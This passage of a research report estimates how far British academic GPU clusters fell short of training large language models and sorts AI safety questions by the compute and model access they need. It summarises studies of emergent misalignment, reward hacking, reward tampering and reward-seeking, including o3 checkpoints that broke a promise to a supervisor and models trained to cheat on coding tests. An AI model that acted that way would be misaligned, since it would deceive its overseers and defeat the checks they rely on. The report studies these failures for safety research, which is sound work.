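Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs available. There could still be a compute divide in work on the largest models, which depends on the researchers with the most GPUs rather than the average researcher. Fifteen people, or 7% of those who gave a number, had more than 100 GPUs each, and together they had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. People with this many GPUs were most common in large companies. Most industry researchers may have had little more compute than academics, while a few had enough to train very large models.

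British academics with access to JADE 2 could use up to 48 GPUs, whereas only 13% of the survey's respondents had more than 22. This comparison overstates the advantage of JADE 2 users, because only a few of them could reach that maximum at the same time, while the survey asked for the average number available. Even so, it suggests that academics in many countries, not only Britain, were short of GPUs.

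*$100K or 100 Days* surveyed only 50 people, from 35 institutions around the world, so it probably included few British academics. About 60% were PhD students. Some could use 8 to 16 GPUs for days at a time, but 41% could not run a job across several servers on their institution's cluster, whereas Baskerville's users could do so from the start. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

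Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% had trained a language or vision model of up to a billion parameters from scratch. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower. According to the paper, this suggests that most would have run experiments that needed more compute if they had had the hardware.

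## How far short did the machines fall of what a large model needed?

Training GPT-3 on JADE 2 would have taken about 190 days with all 504 GPUs devoted to it. A JADE 2 user could normally use no more than one eight-GPU server for a single model, and training GPT-3 on that would have taken about 33 years. The newer A100 machines came closer. Wilkes3 had almost as many GPUs as French researchers used to train BLOOM in 2022, but researchers in many fields shared it.

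### The calculation

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token to estimate training compute. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule ignores attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with one another, because it usually adds less than 10%.

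Some models use only a small share of their parameters on each token, and the rule counts only the parameters in use. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but took about a quarter of the compute to train.

Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives the time it takes:

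training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

A standard V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at low precision, and an A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴. At 30% utilisation, JADE 2's 504 GPUs would perform 504 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 1.89 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 at that speed would take 16.6 million seconds, or 192 days.

Two later models took more compute to train than GPT-3. Chinchilla is much smaller than GPT-3, with 70 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and took about the same compute. They concluded that developers should increase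 parameters and training data in equal proportion. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

The table applies the formula to the British machines, with 30% utilisation for V100s and 40% for A100s.

| Hardware | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One JADE 2 server, 8 V100s | 33 years | 62 years | 264 years |
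| Largest standard Baskerville job, 32 A100s | 2.5 years | 4.7 years | 20 years |
| All of JADE 2, 504 V100s | 192 days | 360 days | 4.2 years |
| All of Baskerville, 208 A100s | 140 days | 262 days | 3.1 years |
| All of Wilkes3, 320 A100s | 91 days | 170 days | 2 years |

The Baskerville row uses the 2023 panel's count of 208 GPUs. With the 184 it had when it opened, training GPT-3 would have taken 158 days. Training PaLM would have occupied all of JADE 2 for about as long as that system was in service.

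Smaller models were feasible. OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which took 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP. Baskerville's largest standard job could have done that in a week. At the same rate, the larger version of RoBERTa, a leading language model of 2019, would have taken 12 days, slightly more than one ten-day job. The full GPT-3 would have taken 91 ten-day jobs in a row.

### How much the assumptions matter

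Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula, because real systems lose time to memory and communication. Patterson and colleagues report that OpenAI's V100s averaged 2.46 × 10¹³ FLOP per second while training GPT-3, 20% of their peak.

*BLOOM* (2022) reports a higher figure, 50% of peak in the fastest configuration, but this probably includes some repeated work. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which raises the compute from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 8. Excluding the repeated work lowers the 50% to about 38%. Dividing BLOOM's total FLOP by its total GPU-hours gives an average of 32% for the whole run, so 40% is slightly generous for a British A100 machine.

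| Utilisation | GPT-3 on all of JADE 2 | GPT-3 on all of Baskerville |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 288 days | 280 days |
| 30% | 192 days | 187 days |
| 40% | 144 days | 140 days |
| 50% | 115 days | 112 days |

The two machines take almost the same time at the same utilisation, because 208 A100s have about the same combined peak speed as 504 V100s. Baskerville's 50-day advantage in the first table comes almost entirely from the higher utilisation assumed for A100s.

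An inexperienced group might have done worse than any row of this table. *$100K or 100 Days* timed the training of small language models with default settings and found that it took about six times as long as the chips' peak speeds implied, a utilisation of about 17%. Better settings made training 4.3 times faster on average, but finding them required searching up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods.

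JADE 2's chips were also slower than standard V100s. The University of Sheffield lists JADE 2's servers as the MAX-Q version, which limits the chips' power to save electricity. The calculation above uses the full V100 speed. If the limit reduced that speed by a fifth, to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training GPT-3 would have taken about 240 days on all of JADE 2 and 42 years on a single server. The one-fifth reduction is an assumption, but no plausible reduction would bring the single-server time below 30 years at 30% utilisation.

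All of these estimates also assume that the run works first time, that no chip fails and that nobody else uses the machine.

### Why a large model needs many connected chips

The 33-year figure accounts only for arithmetic. GPT-3 would not have fitted on a JADE 2 server, because the model's parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes and the server's eight GPUs had 256 gigabytes of memory in total.

Training needs much more memory than that. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a trillion-parameter model whose saved state filled 13.8 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3 would need about 2.4 terabytes, which would fill ten JADE 2 servers or thirty 80-gigabyte A100s before the software stored any intermediate results. Software can move some of this into a server's ordinary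 memory, which slows training, but each JADE 2 server had only 512 gigabytes of that.

Engineers therefore split a large model across many GPUs, usually in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic in a single layer. They have to combine their results several times per layer, so Narayanan and colleagues recommend keeping tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest. In pipeline parallelism, different servers hold different layers and pass results along. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text, and the system averages their corrections before every update.

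Each method makes some GPUs wait. In a simple pipeline with *p* stages, the software divides each batch of text into *m* pieces and sends them through one after another. The later stages are idle at the start and the earlier ones at the end. The ratio of idle time to working time is (*p* − 1) ÷ *m*, so a pipeline with eight stages has a ratio of 88% with eight pieces and 11% with 64. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor choice of methods could halve the speed of training even on a fast network.

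The network also has to carry a lot of data. In the trillion-parameter test, 3,072 A100s exchanged corrections between copies of the model at about 13 terabytes per second. That is roughly a thousand times the capacity of a single 100-gigabit network port, a common type on GPU servers.

The GPUs in Cambridge and Birmingham could not have worked efficiently as one machine, because exchanging data between the sites would have taken too long. Suppose that Wilkes3 and Baskerville had each held a copy of GPT-3 and trained it together. Their 528 GPUs would have needed about 50 seconds to process each batch of about 3.1 million tokens at 40% utilisation. The two sites would then have had to exchange a correction for every parameter, or 350 gigabytes each way, which takes 28 seconds over a dedicated 100-gigabit link. If the GPUs waited for each exchange to finish, the run would have taken 86 days,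 only five fewer than on Wilkes3 alone. Over a 10-gigabit link it would have taken a year.

Better software could have done some of the exchange during the arithmetic. But the two machines also had separate queues and staff, and a fault at either site would have stopped both.

The network within JADE 2 may have been good enough. NVIDIA's manual for the standard version of JADE 2's servers lists four 100-gigabit ports per server, which matches the links on the French servers that trained BLOOM. The age of JADE 2's V100 chips was a bigger problem. In the BLOOM team's trials on V100s, a 104-billion-parameter model became numerically unstable and could not recover. The team suspected the model's 16-bit number format, which covers only a narrow range of values. A100s support another 16-bit format with a much wider range, and switching to it solved the problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s,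 so a model of that size was possible on the older chips, but a British team would have needed the skill to keep the run stable.

### The runs that took place

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, or 3.6 million GPU-hours, according to Patterson and colleagues. JADE 2 had chips of the same generation, but only about a twentieth as many.

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, is a better comparison for Britain because it was trained on a public machine, the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Training it on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The team used 384 A100 GPUs, in 48 servers of eight, for about three and a half months. Narayanan and colleagues had estimated in 2021 that 384 A100s could train GPT-3 in 84 days. Scaling that estimate up for BLOOM's extra compute gives 103 days, very close to the actual time.

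One or two of the BLOOM team's 384 GPUs failed each week, so the team kept four spare servers ready and saved the model every three hours. Software bugs and full disks also stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. A group on JADE 2 would have faced similar faults as well as the 24-hour limit.

*GLM-130B* (2022) describes another model of this size, a 130-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese that Tsinghua University trained with the Chinese company Zhipu.AI. According to the UK government's 2023 compute review, the training run used 768 A100s for more than two months, or at least 1.1 million GPU-hours, about the same as BLOOM. Academics could therefore train models of GPT-3's size in 2022 if a government or a company gave them several hundred A100s for a few months.

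Britain's Wilkes3 and Baskerville together had 528 A100s, more than the 384 used to train BLOOM, but neither machine had that many on its own. Wilkes3 came close, and could have trained BLOOM in a little over four months if it had run no other jobs.

BLOOM's final training run used 1.08 million GPU-hours, which is 39% of what Wilkes3 could supply in a year. But Wilkes3 was never empty, and Cambridge had already allocated its time six months ahead. The BLOOM team estimated that the final run caused 37% of the project's computing emissions, with the rest coming from trial runs, evaluation and other work. If compute divides in the same way, the whole project took about 2.9 million GPU-hours, slightly more than Wilkes3 could supply in a year. Jean Zay was large enough to set aside 52 servers for BLOOM while sharing its storage with other users. On Wilkes3, the same project would have displaced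 all the other users, including chemists, physicists and engineers.

For a model of BLOOM's size, then, the main obstacle was that Britain had divided its A100s between sites and promised them to many users, but it had too few for the largest company models. According to the UK government's review, Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022, some of them rented from Microsoft. Wilkes3 had one sixty-seventh as many. At 40% utilisation, which is hard to sustain on so many chips, Meta's A100s could train GPT-3 in about 33 hours.

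### What a large run cost

At Cambridge's 2021 price of £0.55 per GPU-hour, BLOOM's final run would have cost about £600,000. A research grant could cover that, but researchers would also have needed enough free time on the machine.

Buying the hardware would have cost much more. According to *Future of compute review*, GovAI's evidence to the 2023 panel, an Nvidia server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s cost more than $199,000 at its release. At that price, the 48 servers in BLOOM's run would have cost more than $9.5 million, excluding the network, storage and building. EPSRC's award for JADE 2 was £5.5 million. A typical Tier 2 award would not have covered a machine that could handle even one BLOOM-sized run at a time.

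Renting cost more than buying for a group that needed GPUs all the time. *$100K or 100 Days* found that reserving an eight-A100 server from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while buying one cost less than $200,000. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the real difference was smaller.

Google trained PaLM on thousands of its own chips for more than 64 days. GovAI estimated that the training would have cost between $9 million and $23 million at cloud prices. Even the lower figure, which would pay for only one training run on rented chips, is more than EPSRC spent on JADE 2.

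### Why the gap widened

JADE 2 had the same 504 V100s when it closed as when it opened about four years earlier, while training runs grew quickly. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) studied 121 milestone systems and found that training compute had doubled every 4 to 9 months since about 2010, compared with every 17 to 29 months before. If compute doubles every six months, GovAI's figure, it doubles eight times in four years, making training runs about 250 times as large.

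That is probably too high for the very largest models. The AI Now Institute's *compute and ai* reports that the trend split in two after 2015, with compute doubling about every 5.7 months for ordinary-sized models and every 9.9 months for large-scale ones. The slower rate gives a factor of about 30 in four years. Compute grew by a factor of eight in the roughly two years from GPT-3 to PaLM, which suggests a factor of about 64 in four years. The gap between a fixed machine and the largest runs therefore grew by a factor of somewhere between 30 and 250 in four years, more likely in the lower half of that range.

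JADE 2 could perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP if the whole machine ran for a year at 30% utilisation. That was enough to train nearly two models like GPT-3, the largest of 2020, but only a quarter of the compute used to train PaLM in 2022.

Replacing the machine on time would not have solved the problem. According to GovAI's evidence, the compute a GPU provides for its price doubled only every two and a half years. A funder that replaced a machine after four years for the same money would have got about three times the compute. To keep up with even thirtyfold growth, it would have had to spend ten times as much on each new machine. Companies did increase their spending this way, by using more chips for longer, but public budgets for Tier 2 machines did not grow nearly as fast.

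Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the training compute of notable models continues to grow, doubling about every five months. They add that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities.

Small models now take as much compute to train as the largest models of 2020. *UberWeb* (2026) lists an open Llama model from Meta with only eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3's. Trinity Large, another open model on the list, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

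The largest company models take far more compute to train. Projecting forward from PaLM to late 2026 gives about 10²⁶ FLOP if compute doubled every ten months, and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it doubled every five months, which is Allen and Taufer's rate. The second figure is probably too high, because their rate covers notable models of all sizes. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 170 years on the whole of JADE 2.

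## Which safety questions need a very large model, and which do not?

Very few safety questions require researchers to train a very large model themselves. Many require some access to an existing one, and getting the owner's permission is then often a bigger barrier than compute. The table sorts questions by the access they need and gives compute in A100 GPU-hours.

| Access needed | Example question | Compute | Main barrier |
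|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can a proof guarantee that a program stays within set limits? | An ordinary computer at most | Neither |
| A small model trained from scratch | Does a game-playing agent learn the intended goal? | One GPU for hours or days | Neither, at most universities |
| Answers from a large model | How often does it give harmful answers to harmless questions? | Up to a few hundred GPU-hours | Permission if closed, memory if open-weight |
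| Fine-tuning a large model | Does training it on faulty code make it harmful in other ways? | 1 to 2 GPU-hours for 32 billion parameters | Permission if closed, memory if open-weight |
| Its parameters and activations | Which internal patterns produce the harmful answers? | Little more than running the model | Permission |
| Checkpoints from its training | When did a harmful tendency appear? | Thousands of GPU-hours | Permission |
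| Control of the training run | Would different training have prevented it? | About a million GPU-hours per run at BLOOM's size | Compute and staff |

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes text. Checkpoints are copies of its parameters that developers save during training.

Researchers can write definitions and prove theorems without much computing power, and the results can help them decide whether an experiment is worth running. For example, a model that tries to get a high score from the program grading it behaves the same as a model that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Ordinary testing cannot tell the two apart until someone works out when they would behave differently.

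Small models can show that a failure is possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Networks that play simple games are small enough to train on one GPU.

Researchers who need only a large model's answers can use an API. The model's owner then supplies the compute, but also decides what the user sees. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), Ruis, Khan and colleagues at UCL tested whether language models understand implied meanings, such as "I have to work" in reply to a party invitation. They compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no". When they later added ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI did not provide those probabilities, so they had to ask for a yes or no and score the answer.

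Fine-tuning through an API has similar limits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service does not give users the intermediate versions of a fine-tuned model, so they cannot see when a problem began. Fine-tuning itself can take little compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶), or 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take one A100 at 40% utilisation about 1.3 hours.

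To study a model's activations, researchers need its parameters on a machine they control, and companies often keep parameters private. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies do this partly to stop competitors from benefiting.

Researchers have to retrain a model to learn whether different training would have prevented a problem. In 2022 hardly any academics could retrain a large language model. Besiroglu and colleagues count 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year. Industry laboratories produced 16 of them on their own, and academic institutions produced one on their own. They add that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whereas PhD students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams.

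### The cost of running BLOOM

Running a large model takes far less hardware than training it, but still more than most research groups owned. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. In *Future of compute review*, GovAI used BLOOM to argue that the compute divide also affects people who only want to experiment on a finished model. BLOOM could run on one server with eight A100 GPUs and 640 gigabytes of memory, priced at more than $199,000. Training it took 48 such servers for three and a half months. BLOOM would have fitted on two of Wilkes3's 80 servers.

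In October 2022, Ruis and colleagues tested BLOOM and OPT-175B, a Meta model of almost the same size, on sixteen 40-gigabyte A100s. They used 600 short exchanges, six ways of wording the question, and between 0 and 30 worked examples in the prompt. They recorded a total of 11.4 hours for the six sets of tests on OPT-175B, or up to 183 GPU-hours, which would cost about £100 at Cambridge's 2021 price.

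BLOOM's final training run used 1.08 million GPU-hours, about 6,000 times as many as the UCL tests. Repeating those tests a hundred times would have used less than 2% of the training compute.

The difficulty was getting enough memory in one place. *Petals* (2022), a paper on running large models across many small machines, calculates that consumer graphics cards have enough arithmetic power to run a step of BLOOM in under a second. But each card holds only 8 gigabytes, so the model would need 44 of them. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two cuts the memory needed by half and slows the model by about 5% when it writes one text at a time. BLOOM would then take 176 gigabytes, less than the 256 gigabytes on a JADE 2 server. However, the V100s in that server lacked the fast 8-bit circuits of later chips, so BLOOM might have run slowly.

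Fine-tuning all of BLOOM's parameters would have been much harder, because it would have needed about as much memory as training GPT-3, or the combined memory of some thirty of the larger A100s. Many researchers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA needs little more memory than running the model.

### Do small models behave like large ones?

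The case for large models is that some behaviours appear only with scale. If a small model cannot keep track of what a supervisor knows, researchers cannot use it to study how models deceive supervisors. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while the largest did well. If harmful abilities appear in the same way, academics limited to small models would discover them only after a company had built a model that had them.

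Large models may also work differently inside. Even BLOOM's developers, who controlled a large training run, tested most of their design choices on models with 1.3 billion parameters because they lacked the resources to repeat the full run. Other researchers then reported that in models above 6.7 billion parameters, a few internal values become far larger than the rest. *BLOOM* says this casts doubt on whether results from the small models hold for the full one.

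The type of fine-tuning also matters, and in the UCL tests it made more difference than a 1,600-fold increase in parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, picked the right implied meaning 54.2% of the time. Google's BERT, with 110 million, scored 54.8%, and guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-3 reached 57.7%, while a related model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 72.3%.

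People who defend small models argue that many failures come from the training data or the training goal, and that researchers can isolate these at any model size. A small model also needs so little compute that researchers can train it dozens of times, changing one thing each time. If an agent learns the wrong goal because two goals always coincided in training, making the agent larger does not remove the ambiguity.

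### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Emergent misalignment is a good test of both arguments because researchers have looked for it in models of very different sizes. It happens when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Researchers first reported it in February 2025, after the period this report covers.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for, did not have a similar effect. The rate rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1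 and was close to zero in weaker models. On this evidence alone, an academic with only a small model would have missed the effect.

Within months, Turner, Soligo and co-authors (2025) produced emergent misalignment in open-weight models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (summarised by Betley and colleagues). They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. Training a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough to produce the effect. By the same estimate, fine-tuning the half-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens would take one JADE 2 GPU about four minutes.

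The original insecure-code result carried over less well. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, then asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences. One was about what the writer would do after a betrayal. The largest model's completion described ending the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but threatening the person with a gun when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code.

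Only two of the 12 models became more harmful in both repetitions of the experiment, and they had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The smallest models barely changed. A group with an eight-billion-parameter model and the insecure-code data would probably have concluded that the effect did not exist.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, although the larger ones changed more. This result gives only limited support to the case for small models, because medical advice is close in subject to questions about harm and safety, so a model trained on it needs to generalise less.

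Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that insecure code has a consistent effect only above 200 billion parameters. That threshold is doubtful because their correlation between size and misalignment (0.67) is based on 13 models, few of them very large, and relies on a guess at the size of GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues also found the effect with insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of harmful answers could misbehave in very different ways. A small model that matches a large one on the overall rate may therefore be a poor guide to the large one's behaviour.

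Some results fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to model size. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same content in different formats, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. Putting the data into a less effective format cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after very few good examples, largely because of a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. OpenAI had reported a quick recovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the effect of insecure code. The later result is a reason to check whether OpenAI's was an artefact, though it does not prove that it was. Outsiders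 can do much of that checking on open-weight models.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid the problem by stopping fine-tuning early, when the model had learned most of the task. Betley and colleagues, working with a 32-billion-parameter model, doubted that this would work. The two groups used different tests, so model size may not explain the disagreement.

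### Looking inside the models

Outsiders could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but only OpenAI could examine its activations. OpenAI's researchers identified internal features that grew stronger during harmful fine-tuning, including one they linked to a "toxic persona". Academics have had to look for similar patterns in open-weight models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), from Oxford, reports that a persona direction, a particular pattern in the activations, causes emergent misalignment in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

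This mechanism seems to exist in both large closed models and smaller open ones, but Li and colleagues dispute that it is general. They fine-tuned copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on different data and compared the resulting directions. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more harmful. Since the finding did not carry over between these two datasets in the same model, it cannot be assumed to hold in a much larger one.

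They also found a way to predict the effect before any fine-tuning. The closer a question's activations in the original model were to those of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Their models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one of Wilkes3's A100s.

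Together, these studies suggest that small and medium-sized models are useful for investigating causes, and large ones for discovering a problem and measuring how bad it is. But a small model from 2024 may have taken far more compute to train than one from 2021. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the half-billion-parameter version was trained on all of them, it took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth as much as GPT-3. That would have occupied all of JADE 2 for 33 days, or a single server for nearly six years. Academics could do this work cheaply because a company had paid for the training and released the model.

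### Reward-seeking and OpenAI's checkpoints

Even a very large supply of GPUs would not have been enough for some questions. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded in London, studied whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training favours those that score well. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

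The team changed those beliefs to see whether the model's behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders preferred one style of code and users another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy used the style that graders preferred in its documents, the model was reward-seeking. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so little else could explain a switch.

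They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

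British machines could probably have handled the fine-tuning. The team made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, or 144 in total, each trained on about 20 million tokens. OpenAI has not published o3's size. If it had as many parameters as GPT-3, the fine-tuning would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 6,700 GPU-hours, which is 21 hours on all of Wilkes3. The tests would have taken additional time, perhaps several times as long as the fine-tuning, because the team collected roughly 600,000 responses and chips run well below their peak speed when they generate text.

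An academic could not have obtained the checkpoints from o3's training. OpenAI has not released o3's parameters, and its API provides the finished model after safety training. To recreate the checkpoints, a university would have needed OpenAI's data and graders as well as its compute. Apollo's researchers had access because they were working with OpenAI. Some developers publish checkpoints of open models, but researchers cannot use those to find out what happened during o3's training.

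Academics could have done another part of the study, which tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an American safety organisation, had trained both in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So a university with enough GPUs could study whether rewarding cheating makes a model more reward-seeking, but not whether a company's own training had this effect.

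The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The team checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the rise. But they did not repeat the run with a different grader, which would be the most direct way to find out what caused the rise. Only OpenAI could do that for o3, because it requires control of the training.

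## What safety research did British academics do, and how much compute did it use?

British academics' safety research ranged from pen-and-paper theory to tests of GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. Three of the five papers in the table below are theoretical and needed a laptop at most. One trained small networks to play video games, using about 30 GPU-hours per network. The fifth tested GPT-3 over the internet, with the model running on OpenAI's machines.

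Each of the five papers dates from 2021 or 2022, has at least one author at a British university, and addresses a technical question about how AI systems go wrong. The papers were chosen to include theory, small models and large models, so the proportion of each doesn't represent British safety research as a whole. The British university authors were at Oxford, Cambridge or Edinburgh, and every paper also had an author at a company or a foreign university.

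The theoretical papers are about what a system has an incentive to do when it tries to maximise a score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) analyses when an imperfect score is safe to use. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers whether a very capable system would tamper with its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for identifying such incentives in a diagram. The video game experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the tests of GPT-3 are in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021).

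| Paper | Question | Method | Largest model | Hardware stated | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | What does a system have reason to influence? | Proofs about causal diagrams | None | Not applicable | Only things on a path from its decision to its goal |
| Skalse and colleagues | When is an imperfect reward safe? | Proofs, with a small program | None | A personal laptop | Almost never, if the system can randomise its actions |
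| Cohen and colleagues | Would an advanced agent tamper with its reward? | Argument about an idealised agent | None | Not applicable | It would have reason to |
| Langosco and colleagues | Can an agent stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal? | Training on altered video games | A small image-processing network | About 30 GPU-hours on a V100 per run | Yes, in several games |
| Lin and colleagues | Do language models repeat human misconceptions? | 817 test questions | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None, but names OpenAI's API | The largest models were generally the least truthful |

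### Theory about rewards and incentives

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does. This function is often only a proxy for what the designer wants. In one case that Skalse and colleagues cite, a program in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, and their paper gave the first formal definition of it. Skalse was at Oxford, Howe at Mila in Montreal, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge.

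The definition compares policies. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one function and lower it on the other. If no pair of policies does this, the functions are unhackable, and a designer can safely use one as a proxy for the other because raising the proxy score will never lower the true one.

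In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table gives the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of two cleaning plans. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy does so by at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only one point, so the true scores can at most tie. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom can reverse the ranking, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth 2. In the last row, the proxy fails because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

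Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in any environment with a finite number of situations and actions. If the system can randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The main steps of the proof are:

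1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These numbers are its visit counts.
2. To get a policy's total reward, multiply each visit count by the reward for that action and add up the results. Because this sum is linear, policies with equal total reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts.
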